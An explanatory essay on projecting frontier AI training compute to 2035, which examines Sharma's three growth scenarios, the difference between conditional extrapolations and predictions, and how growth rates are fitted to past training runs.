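# Projecting frontier AI training compute to 2035: conditional scenarios, predictions and stress tests

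## Training compute and three scenarios for 2035

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest models, it has grown several-fold a year since about 2010. Forecasters extrapolate that growth to estimate how many chips and how much electricity later models will need, and what those models might be able to do. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) projects training compute to 2035 at three growth rates. The fastest gives about twelve thousand times as much compute in 2035 as the slowest.

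### Operations, training runs and the frontier

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a fractional part. Computers store such numbers much as scientists write them, as a string of digits and an exponent, so 0.00625 becomes 6.25×10^−3. The point "floats" because the exponent sets its place. The legal wording in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition* is slightly wider because it also covers assignments, the steps in which a computer stores a value.

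FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures a rate. People often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPs" can mean either. NVIDIA's R200 chip has a peak training rate of about 3.5×10^16 FLOP/s, according to company figures that Sharma reports. At that rate, a single R200 would need about 270 years to perform 3×10^26 operations, and ten thousand of them would need about ten days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

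A training run turns an untrained network into a usable model. The developer feeds the network data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that its outputs improve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes the pretraining stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, from the reinforcement learning stage, in which it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Training compute is the total over the whole run, and the EU's AI Act likewise refers to the cumulative computation used for training (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A figure for pretraining alone can be misleading, because a growing share of the improvement in AI systems comes from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

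A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time, but the cut-off varies between studies. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, uses the top five language models, while Sharma uses twelve models chosen as representative.

"Frontier" here refers to the models trained with the most compute, which may not be the most capable. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes the stages after pretraining.

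### Why steady multiplication makes a straight line

In 2010, researchers at the University of Montreal trained a small vision network with 3.5×10^14 FLOP, according to a table by Epoch AI. The largest known run in the table is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, which took about 5×10^26 FLOP, more than a trillion times as much. On a linear graph one metre tall with Grok 4 at the top, the 2010 network would sit less than the width of an atom above zero. Even a run of 10^23 FLOP, very large by 2010 standards, would reach only a fifth of a millimetre.

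A logarithmic scale solves this by giving equal distances to equal ratios. Each step up the axis is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, so the 2010 network and Grok 4 stand about twelve steps apart. Now let C be the training compute of a frontier run and g the growth factor, the number by which C multiplies each year. After t years

C(t) = C(0) × g^t

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

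log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C(0) + t × log₁₀ g.

The second equation describes a straight line that starts at log₁₀ C(0) and rises by log₁₀ g each year. In Epoch AI's trend, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. This is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months, and gives the line a slope of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

Straight lines on a logarithmic chart appeal to forecasters largely because they are easy to extend. But the logarithmic scale also makes large differences look small, so a one-centimetre gap between two lines might represent a tenfold difference in chips, power or money.

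### Why people project training compute

Much of the interest in compute projections comes from people who want to use them to forecast what AI will be able to do. As developers add pretraining compute, a model's error in predicting text, called the "loss", falls smoothly and predictably. Performance on practical tasks tends to improve too, though less regularly. Kaplan notes that the loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

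Training compute is only loosely linked to capabilities, so a projection of compute does not show how much capability a given amount will produce. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned out well above the trend in capabilities, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, considered a bigger training run as one likely cause. It quoted a speculation by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. But that is roughly what the long-run compute trend would have given, so compute on that scale can hardly explain a jump above the capability trend by itself. According to IT之家, McCandlish goes further and says that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, and that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders assume. Developers are nonetheless investing hundreds of billions of dollars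 in data centres, expecting computing power to stay important. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 slows, holds its pace or accelerates dramatically.

Anyone who orders a substation or signs a power contract for an AI data centre is relying on some projection of demand. The largest of these data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough electricity for roughly a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that building one that size takes about two years. If training compute grows 5× a year, the compute used in a frontier run grows about 25-fold in that time. Electricity use grows more slowly, because chips improve and runs last longer.

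Some legislators use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight, because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts. According to a compliance briefing by Tech Jacks Solutions, the EU's AI Act treats a model that generates language as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP and presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The European Commission requires providers of models above the higher threshold to assess and mitigate those risks. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

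Frontier training compute soon outgrows a fixed threshold. At 4.2× a year, the middle of Sharma's three rates, it rises tenfold in about nineteen months. By April 2026, twelve notable models had passed the EU's 10^25 threshold, according to an Epoch AI count reported by Tech Jacks Solutions. That same month, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to follow within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Epoch AI has projected how many models will exceed various thresholds up to 2030. Alongside its median projection, it gives a conservative and an aggressive one, with different assumptions about spending on the largest training run, the number of models a year and how many come close to the largest.

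Regulators have to deal with capable models trained on less compute as well as with growth in the largest training runs. McCandlish wants the threshold for large developers lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, because capable models can already be trained with less compute than the higher threshold. backslashN sees the same disclosure as bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because if strong models need less of it, they could be trained on clusters too small to monitor.

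### Sharma's paper and its scenarios

Sharma had a broader question than the size of training runs. The paper, a single-author preprint, is an attempt to estimate how much machine computation a given energy supply could support. Its title refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 proposed ranking civilisations by the power they command: that of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Sharma converts each rung of that ladder into computation with one multiplication:

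computation per second = f × P × η

P is a civilisation's total power in watts, f is the fraction it devotes to computing, and η is energy efficiency, measured in useful operations per joule of electricity. Humanity uses about 2×10^13 watts of primary energy. Sharma sets η at 10^12 FLOP per joule for 2026, well below the peak figures that chip makers advertise. If all of that energy went into computing (f = 1), it would yield 2×10^25 FLOP/s. Sharma divides this by a rough figure of 10^16 FLOP/s for one human brain, which could be off by a factor of ten either way, and gets about two billion brain-equivalents. The paper's main conclusion is that physical capacity does not limit machine computation today, which depends far more on how much energy societies choose to allocate to it.

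That calculation is a snapshot. To see how fast the world is moving towards such ceilings, Sharma turns to frontier training runs and projects their size over nine years:

C(2035) = C(2026) × g^9

C(2026) is the anchor, the starting value from which every path runs. The names of the scenarios are Sharma's own.

| Scenario | 2026 anchor (FLOP) | Growth factor g, per year | Growth over nine years, g^9 | 2035 endpoint (FLOP) |
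|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3×10^26 | 3.51 | about 81,000 | 10^31.4 |
| Better | 3×10^26 | 4.2 | about 407,000 | 10^32.1 |
| Optimistic | 3×10^26 | 10 | 1,000,000,000 | 10^35.5 |

The middle row can be checked by hand. Growth of 4.2× a year multiplies compute by 4.2^3, or about 74.1, over three years and by 74.1^3, or about 407,000, over nine. Multiplying by the anchor of 3×10^26 gives 1.22×10^32 FLOP. The logarithm of 1.22 is 0.09, so this is 10^32.09, which Sharma rounds to 10^32.1.

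Small differences in the exponent represent large differences in compute. In 2035, the Better run (10^32.1) is five times the size of the Current one (10^31.4), entirely because its annual growth factor is 0.69 higher. The Optimistic run is about 2,500 times the size of the Better one.

An error in the anchor shifts all three lines up or down by the same distance and does not compound. Sharma's 3×10^26 is an estimate for the frontier runs of 2026. It looks somewhat low for the very largest of them, since Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is already higher and Greenblatt's guess for Mythos is more than three times as high. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, also uses 3×10^26 for Anthropic's later model Fable 5.0, but guesses 1.5×10^27 for a larger run that the company has put off until January 2027. These are outsiders' numbers, since laboratories mostly keep their training compute secret.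 Starting from 10^27 would add about 0.5 to each exponent in the last column, which equals ten months of growth in the Better scenario. The 0.5 is most of the 0.7 gap between Current and Better, but small compared with the 3.4 gap between Better and Optimistic.

"Optimistic" means only that there is a lot of compute, and "Current" is the slowest of the three paths. Both "Current" and "Better" grow more slowly than the 5× a year that Epoch AI finds for frontier language models since 2020. Growth of 5× a year from the same anchor would lead to about 10^32.8.

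Sharma describes all three scenarios as "conditional extrapolations rather than predictions", meaning that they show what follows if a given growth rate holds, not what will happen or how probable it is. The first two rates are historical fits, estimated from the training compute of past models. Current comes from Sharma's own regression through the twelve models, and Better comes from a 2022 estimate by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. The Optimistic rate is a feasibility benchmark, a rate set by what power, chips, money and time might allow, and Sharma bases it on announced plans for very large data centres and chip factories. Sharma calculates that its endpoint is physically out of reach unless energy efficiency improves enormously, and so treats it as a stress test, a deliberately extreme scenario run to find out which assumption fails first.

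## What separates a conditional extrapolation from a prediction

Sharma's disclaimer about the three scenarios has a long history. Demographers first separated projections from forecasts in the 1940s, after an unexpected rise in births had embarrassed them, and climate scientists, energy analysts and central bankers now make a similar distinction. The distinction is logically sound, but it makes it hard to say what could prove a scenario's author wrong.

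### How four fields use the words

In *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1984) recounts how population forecasts came to be called projections. P. K. Whelpton, a pioneer of the field, called his figures for future populations "estimates", and nobody questioned the word. Then the birth rate rose in the mid-1940s, and the published figures proved conspicuously wrong. Demand was too strong for national statistical agencies to stop publishing them, but such visible errors might lead the public to distrust the censuses too. So the agencies began calling the figures "projections", meaning that they followed from stated assumptions and made no claim about the future.

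Users continued to treat population projections as forecasts, since a census bureau was unlikely to publish assumptions it thought unreasonable. Keyfitz regards the arrangement as a useful fiction because it protected the agencies and still gave planners their numbers. By 1982 the United Nations had largely abandoned this fiction and described its medium variant as the more likely course, while the US Census Bureau still only listed its assumptions.

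Climate science has careful definitions of projections and scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Glossary* defines a projection as a potential future evolution of some quantity, conditional on assumptions "that may or may not be realized". It defines a scenario as a plausible account of the future based on consistent assumptions about its main causes, such as prices and the pace of technological change, and says that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. In practice, the scenario supplies the assumptions, such as a path for emissions, and a model calculates the projection from them.

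A climate prediction is an attempt to estimate what the climate will actually do, starting from a particular state, according to a panel definition reproduced in the California Public Utilities Commission's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*. Such predictions are usually probabilistic, because small differences in the starting state can greatly affect the outcome. According to the glossary entry *prediction* from IPBES, the intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity, a projection becomes a prediction when someone calls it the most likely, so a projection can become a prediction even if its numbers stay the same.

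The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes an annual outlook with several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", according to its *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025). Two of the three main scenarios set starting conditions and follow where they lead. The third maps a route to net zero emissions by 2050. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reports that, in the 2026 edition, electricity's share of the world's final energy use in 2035 is 28% under current policies, 29% under stated policies and 35% on the net zero route.

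Central banks combine conditional extrapolation and prediction in their forecasts. The Bank of England has long published probability ranges for inflation that are conditional on interest rates following the path financial markets expect. The bank sets the main rate and may well choose a different path. The central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden instead publish the path they expect their own rate to take, which makes the rate part of the forecast.

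### From scenarios to probabilities

A conditional statement gives P(outcome | assumption), the probability of an outcome if some assumption holds. A prediction needs the probability of the outcome itself, and the law of total probability connects the two:

P(outcome) = Σ P(outcome | assumption i) × P(assumption i)

The sum runs over mutually exclusive assumptions that cover every possibility. The weights are the probabilities of these assumptions, so they add up to one. A set of scenarios without these weights is not a probability distribution, however many scenarios it contains.

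Suppose the outcome of interest is a training run of at least 10^32 FLOP in 2035, and accept Sharma's anchor of 3×10^26 FLOP for 2026. The Current scenario ends below that level, and the Better and Optimistic scenarios end above it. P(outcome | assumption) is therefore 0, 1 and 1. No uncertainty remains inside any of the scenarios, so all of it must sit in the weights, which Sharma does not give. Solving 3×10^26 × g^9 = 10^32 gives a growth factor g of about 4.1. Asking how likely such a run is comes to the same thing as asking how likely compute is to grow by at least 4.1× a year on average, and none of Sharma's arithmetic bears on that. (Epoch AI does commit itself, by using the continued trend as its default prediction.)

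To turn the three scenarios into a prediction, a forecaster would have to replace their annual growth factors of 3.51, 4.2 and 10 with ranges that run from stagnation to beyond 10×, and then give each range a probability. Assigning probabilities to the three exact values would leave out nearly everything that could happen, including the 5× a year that Epoch AI finds for recent language models and a slowdown to 2×.

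Readers tend to treat the top and bottom paths as limits and the middle one as the best guess. Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, criticized high and low population variants that came with no probability that the outcome would fall between them. He argued that unless users know whether that probability is 50% or 99.9%, the outer variants add little to the middle one, which people ordinarily use as the forecast. This reading is even less suitable for Sharma's scenarios, because the lowest path continues a historical growth rate rather than setting a cautious lower limit, and no path has growth slowing down.

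Demographers have since supplied the missing probabilities. *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?* (Lutz and Goldstein, 2004) introduced a collection that included work on official probabilistic forecasts at the US Census Bureau. The collection also included Brian O'Neill's conditional probabilistic projection, a hybrid that gives a spread of probabilities within a scenario. The Bank of England's inflation ranges have the same structure.

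### Two kinds of "if"

"If training compute grows 4.2× a year from 3×10^26 FLOP in 2026, the frontier run of 2035 will take 10^32.1 FLOP." Whatever happens before 2035, only a calculation error could make this statement false. Malthus argued in much the same way about population. As Keyfitz points out, he described the properties of a geometric progression and left readers to work out where a doubling every 25 years, the American rate of his time, would lead. An arithmetical conditional is useful because it shows how much growth a modest-looking annual rate produces over time.

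The claim "If investment continues and no rule stops it, training compute will grow 4.2× a year" can be wrong even if both conditions hold. Chip factories might fall behind on their orders, or developers might use their new chips to serve customers or for many medium-sized training runs. Because the claim is causal, it needs evidence about how investment leads to larger runs, which calculating 4.2^9 correctly doesn't provide.

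Most of Sharma's projection is arithmetical. But few people would care about 4.2^9 without a reason to think 4.2× growth might continue, so readers usually add their own causal claim.

Even with a sound causal conditional, a forecaster still has to predict whether the condition will be met. Keyfitz gives the example of research by David Heer, who found that economic development raises literacy and lowers infant mortality, and that both changes reduce the number of children people have. If Heer was right, demographers could predict births from literacy and infant mortality. But those are also hard to predict, and literacy may have little effect until it passes some threshold that nobody can locate in advance. The US National Academies also note that theories of population change may be strongly conditional, or unusable without difficult predictions about matters outside demography. Compute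 forecasters have the same problem, since investment and regulation in 2032 are no easier to predict than training compute.

### Scoring predictions and conditionals

The usual way to test a probability is to wait and score it. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to a run of 10^32 FLOP by 2035 scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. One result proves little, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Over many questions, though, it becomes clear whether the things a forecaster called 90% likely happened about 90% of the time. The IPCC cautions that no single measure can summarise every aspect of a forecast's quality.

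Long horizons make forecasts slow to check. Keyfitz notes that economists who forecast unemployment find out within months how they did, whereas a demographer may wait 20 or 30 years, which is most of a career. AI forecasters have few past results to learn from so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Language models drafted most of the report under human direction.

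Conditional forecasts are harder to score. If the condition is met, scorers can treat the forecast like any other, but if not, they usually void the question and the forecaster's score doesn't change. Forecasters therefore have little incentive to think hard about conditions that will probably never be met.

Suppose the largest training run of 2035 uses 10^30 FLOP. A prediction of 10^32.1 FLOP would have been too high by a factor of about 120. The result would not refute the Better scenario, because that scenario only covers compute growth of 4.2× a year, and actual growth would have been about 2.5× a year.

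A conditional projection can sometimes be tested even when its assumed inputs turn out to be wrong. Climate researchers can run an old model with the emissions that actually occurred and compare the resulting temperatures with the record, which tests the model separately from the guess about emissions. Economists can do the same with an inflation model and actual interest rates. This doesn't work for C(2026) × g^9, because with the correct 2026 figure and the actual growth factor, the formula returns the actual 2035 compute by construction.

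Some demographers have scored projections as if they were forecasts. Keilman (1998) reviews several such studies of United Nations projections from the 1950s and 1960s. Errors were large for regions with fast population growth and for projections made in the early 1950s. Keyfitz compared about a thousand population forecasts with what happened later. Users can draw on a record like that to attach a margin of error to the next projection, even if its author doesn't offer one.

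Nobody has to wait until 2035 to check Sharma's assumptions. From the 2026 anchor, the three growth factors imply these frontier runs along the way:

| Year | Current (3.51×) | Better (4.2×) | Optimistic (10×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.1×10^27 FLOP | 1.3×10^27 FLOP | 3×10^27 FLOP |
| 2028 | 3.7×10^27 FLOP | 5.3×10^27 FLOP | 3×10^28 FLOP |
| 2030 | 4.6×10^28 FLOP | 9.3×10^28 FLOP | 3×10^30 FLOP |

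The Optimistic path separates from the others quickly. If no run has passed 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, compute would have to grow by about 12× a year for the next seven years to reach the Optimistic endpoint. The two slower paths are much harder to tell apart because they differ by a factor of 1.4 in 2028 and 2 in 2030, while outsiders' estimates of the largest runs so far differ by a factor of 3.

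Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should prompt a rethink. For example, they say that AI systems able to complete, on their own, software projects that take several weeks would call for revising scenarios with longer timelines. A training run of a stated size by a stated year would serve the same purpose.

### "Not a prediction" as a shield

Critics can fairly object that readers use the number as a forecast despite the disclaimer, which lets the author look far-sighted if the number comes true and deny having predicted anything if it doesn't.

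Keyfitz made this case against official demographers, who "protect themselves by calling their work projections". He also found that the agencies stated their assumptions vaguely or, often, not at all, and never published enough data for anyone to reproduce the results. He decided to judge the projections as forecasts because users took them that way and the agencies hardly mentioned the conditions.

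Readers still sometimes treat conditional scenarios as forecasts. The IEA's 2026 outlook describes how far the world could cut oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, from 20 million barrels a day before the Iran war to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035. *Erstmals wird weltweit mehr gekühlt als geheizt* (Süddeutsche Zeitung, 2026) presents these as scenario figures and quotes the agency calling the outcome an extreme case. Daily Sabah's *No going back 'to way it was before' Iran war's energy shock* presents the same numbers as what the agency "forecasts" could happen. Sharma also calls the IEA's figures forecasts when discussing whether energy use is growing fast enough.

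A published number can also influence decisions. Keyfitz cites the official *Statistical Abstract of the United States* for 1975, which gave a figure of 22,442 kilowatt-hours for electricity use per person in 1990. Use had risen from 4,229 kilowatt-hours in 1960 to 8,902 in 1973, or 5.9% a year. The 1990 figure implied growth of 5.6% a year from then on, so it was close to a plain extrapolation. Keyfitz writes that its appearance in that volume made it a strong argument for expanding the electric utilities. A projection of training compute could likewise become an argument for building data centres and power lines.

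Defenders of unweighted scenarios have good arguments. Some statisticians refuse to attach probabilities because a published margin of error would suggest that they know more than they do. Others point out that a scenario can be useful because its assumption fails. The IPCC (2014) describes its baseline scenarios as counterfactual constructions, which show the emissions that would occur without further policy effort. Such a baseline is useful if it prompts governments to act, even though their action prevents it from coming true.

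Planners can also use scenarios without agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a conflict over Taiwan, which defence officials prepare for even if they consider it improbable. A probability alone doesn't help much with a decision. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance, and a well-chosen conditional can address this question. Sarma and colleagues still think that compute trends carry some predictive signal.

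Keyfitz adds that relying on a single population figure can help coordinate plans, even if the figure is wrong. A telephone company that bases all its plans on one figure will at least build exchanges, lines and handsets in matching quantities.

These replies justify leaving out the weights, but an author still has to explain the choice of assumptions. There are infinitely many possible growth rates, so publishing three of them implies that those three deserve attention. The choice can also be political. The US Census Bureau's assumption of 450,000 net immigrants a year implied that there was no illegal immigration, and Keyfitz suspected that the bureau did not want to accuse the Justice Department of tolerating large-scale lawbreaking.

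Outsiders also commonly argue about whether a scenario's assumptions are realistic, even when it carries a disclaimer. In 2025 the IEA brought back a scenario in which governments adopt no new policies. The shareholder advocacy group ACCR (2025) quoted the agency's warning that the scenario was not a forecast, but still criticised the assumption as implausible. The Institute for Energy Research (2025), an American advocacy group, preferred that scenario and called an earlier, greener one unrealistic.

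Keyfitz's complaint applies less to Sharma's extrapolations than to the old official projections. The paper gives the anchor, the growth factors and the number of years, so a reader can reproduce all three endpoints with a calculator, and it explains where each rate comes from. As long as Sharma says only that these endpoints follow from these rates, it is legitimate to defend them as conditional, because there is no forecast that could be wrong. But the paper also makes claims that go beyond this.

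### Feasible, plausible and probable

In 2006, Lena Börjeson and colleagues classified scenarios by the question they are used to answer. Predictive scenarios address "what will happen?", explorative scenarios "what can happen?" and normative scenarios "how can we reach a particular target?" The predictive group includes what-if scenarios, which describe what will happen if a specified event occurs. The IEA uses similar terms in the *World Energy Outlook 2025*, where exploratory scenarios follow from assumptions about existing policies and normative pathways meet climate and energy goals in full.

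An explorative scenario only has to be plausible, which is a much weaker condition than being probable. Any number of incompatible futures can be plausible at once, but their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Adding detail to a scenario often makes it easier to believe, but cannot make it more probable.

A set of plausible scenarios can differ greatly from a probability distribution. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes its scenarios of advanced AI as not predictive. It built them from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the public can download a powerful model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. It left out the possibility that powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale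 misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. The number of scenarios that involve misuse therefore doesn't indicate how likely misuse is. The team also acknowledges that judgements of plausibility vary from person to person.

Sharma makes a judgement of this kind by writing that the Current and Better scenarios "remain feasible on the 2035 horizon", given efficiency progress that is substantial but not unprecedented. Sharma is claiming that engineers could achieve the necessary efficiency in nine years and that they have achieved something comparable before. That claim could be wrong, even though the scenarios are called conditional extrapolations. Sharma also makes looser judgements of likelihood, for example that announced investments make the Optimistic scenario more plausible.

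The support for the feasibility claim is uneven. Sharma takes it as plausible that the energy used for frontier training will grow between a hundredfold and a thousandfold by 2035. Computation per joule would then have to rise about a hundredfold in the Current scenario, or about 67% a year, and about a thousandfold in the Better scenario, which means more than doubling every year. But in a figure comparing computing capacity per person, Sharma gives the same two scenarios efficiency gains of only tenfold and a hundredfold. To make up the difference, energy use would have to grow about 8,000-fold in the Current scenario and 4,000-fold in the Better one, well beyond the range Sharma calls plausible.

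The precedent is weak too. Sharma's conclusion calls the Current scenario feasible with the "more modest" progress seen between NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin chips and in earlier generations. But earlier in the paper, Sharma explains that Rubin is not strictly more efficient chip for chip, because it also draws much more power. At the lowest precision, used for running finished models, Sharma lists a peak of 4×10^13 operations per joule for Blackwell and only 2.5×10^13 for Rubin. NVIDIA claims an advantage for whole racks, where faster memory and networking make moving data more efficient. That advantage may well be real, but one generation of rack-level gains is weak evidence that efficiency can improve by 67% a year until 2035.

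## Growth rates fitted to past training runs

Two of Sharma's three growth factors, 3.51 and 4.2, come from fitting a straight line to the training compute of past models. The fit is simple and needs only a list of models with their dates and estimated compute. But researchers choose different models and periods, and most of their results fall between 2.3× and 5× a year. Over nine years, growth of 5× a year produces about a thousand times as much compute as growth of 2.3×.

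### From a list of models to a growth rate

Fitting a growth rate requires a rule for which models to include. Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* uses the running maximum, which changes only when a model sets a new record. A fit could also include only one company's flagship models. The choice matters for GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. GPT-5 would lower the recent trend in a fit to OpenAI's flagships but would not affect a running maximum.

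The forecaster also has to decide what counts as training. Epoch AI's comparison, which shows a fall in compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, covers only the final training run. If earlier experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

Developers rarely publish a model's training compute, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. If they know the size of the model and of its training data, they can use a rule of thumb for language models:

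C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) processed during training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 1.75×10^11 × 3×10^11 = 3.15×10^23 FLOP.

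If a developer keeps the model's size secret, outsiders may still know something about the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

According to an analysis of leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak rate of 3.12×10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the cluster would have performed about 6.4×10^25 FLOP in 95 days. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP. The two figures agree if utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reached in practice, was about a third, which is believable for a run of that size.

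Hardware estimates also depend on the number format. Construction Physics explains that a 16-bit number is less precise than a 32-bit one because it uses less memory. Chips process shorter numbers faster, but each operation still counts as one FLOP. An outsider who assumes 8-bit arithmetic when the developer used 16-bit will therefore overestimate the run's compute by a factor of about two.

The forecaster then takes the base-10 logarithm of each estimate and fits a line against date by least squares. The example below uses OpenAI's models. The GPT-1 and GPT-6 Astra figures come from the *New York Times*, as reported in *AI*, a technology newsletter post by Parekh (2026). The GPT-2 and GPT-4 figures come from Construction Physics, and the GPT-3 figure is the one calculated above.

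| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8×10^19 | 19.26 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.3×10^21 | 21.36 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.15×10^23 | 23.50 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 25.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 10^27 | 27.00 |

If t is a model's release date in years, y is its value in the last column, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages of these, the slope of the line is

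b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

The numerator is 39.3 and the denominator is 45.8, so b is 0.86 orders of magnitude a year. The growth factor is 10^b, or 7.2 a year. The doubling time is 12 × log₁₀(2) / b, or about 4.2 months.

The fitted growth factor falls from 7.2 to 5.0 without GPT-1, and to 3.6 without GPT-2 as well. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra alone give 3.0. OpenAI began with a tiny run and could multiply its compute very quickly while it was still using far less than a large budget could buy. Extrapolating a fit that includes those early years also projects this catch-up growth into the future.

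The last step is to choose an anchor, or starting point, for the projection. A forecaster can extend the fitted line itself or start from a recent model and use only the line's slope. In September 2026, the line fitted to all five models is at 4.7×10^27 FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Projections from these two starting points differ by the same factor in every later year because they grow at the same rate.

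### What the published fits measured

Sharma's line is fitted to twelve models, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that took about 10^17 FLOP to train, to frontier runs of 2026, estimated at 3×10^26 FLOP. Its slope corresponds to growth of 3.51× a year, or a doubling every 6.6 months. But compute grew three-billion-fold between the two ends of the sample, which is 4.75× a year over fourteen years. Growth of 3.51× a year would have produced only a 43-million-fold increase, so the fitted line must miss AlexNet, the 2026 runs or both, by a combined factor of about 70.

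A line of best fit doesn't have to pass through the ends of its data, and models in between can legitimately flatten it. But Sharma starts the projection from the 2026 value, not from the line. If the line passes well below the 2026 runs, the projection combines a high starting point with the slope of a line that implies a lower starting point.

Sharma warns that the slope is "fragile to point selection" and says it rises towards 4.2× without BERT-Large, a Google language model from October 2018 that took unusually little compute. This is a slightly odd example, because removing a low point makes a line steeper only if the point is later than the sample's average date, and October 2018 is a little before the middle of the period. If the twelve models were evenly spread over the fourteen years, removing BERT-Large would lower the growth factor, by less than 0.1 even if the model's compute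 were a hundred times below the line. The sample is therefore probably weighted towards the early years.

The first and last models have much more influence, because the formula weights each model by its distance from the average date. In an evenly spread sample, raising the final value from 3×10^26 to 10^27 FLOP would raise Sharma's growth factor from 3.51 to about 3.64. Over nine years, this small change in slope would add almost 40% to the projection. Sharma describes the plotted values as accurate only to an order of magnitude, so errors of this size are quite possible at either end.

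For the Better scenario, Sharma takes a growth rate from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months. A regression through 98 systems from 2010 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 5.6 months (interval 5.0 to 6.2), or growth of 4.4× a year (about 3.8× to 5.3×). Starting the regression in 2012 hardly changes the result. Sharma's rate of 4.2× a year, equivalent to a doubling time of 5.8 months, is slightly below the central growth estimate but well inside the interval.

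The bigger problem is that Sevilla and colleagues' sample of milestone systems includes many models that used far less compute than the largest of their time. Publication date accounts for 70% of the variation in log compute in the 2010–2022 regression, but only 33% from 2016 to 2022, because by then a few companies were training models 10 to 100 times larger than the rest.

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted those large models separately. Across sixteen of them, starting with the Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015, training compute doubled every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3× a year. At that rate, compute would grow from Sharma's anchor to 6×10^29 FLOP in 2035, about 200 times less than in the Better scenario. Sharma doesn't use this rate, although it appears to be the closest thing in the 2022 paper to a frontier growth rate.

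The 2.3× estimate is uncertain, though. It is based on only sixteen models, and Sevilla and colleagues say the apparent slowdown may be noise. They chose the large models by intuition, then found a statistical threshold to justify the choice. The earliest of these models was also exceptionally large for its time, which lowers the fitted growth rate. When they looked only at models that set a new record for compute, they found growth consistent with their main results and equally fast before and after September 2015.

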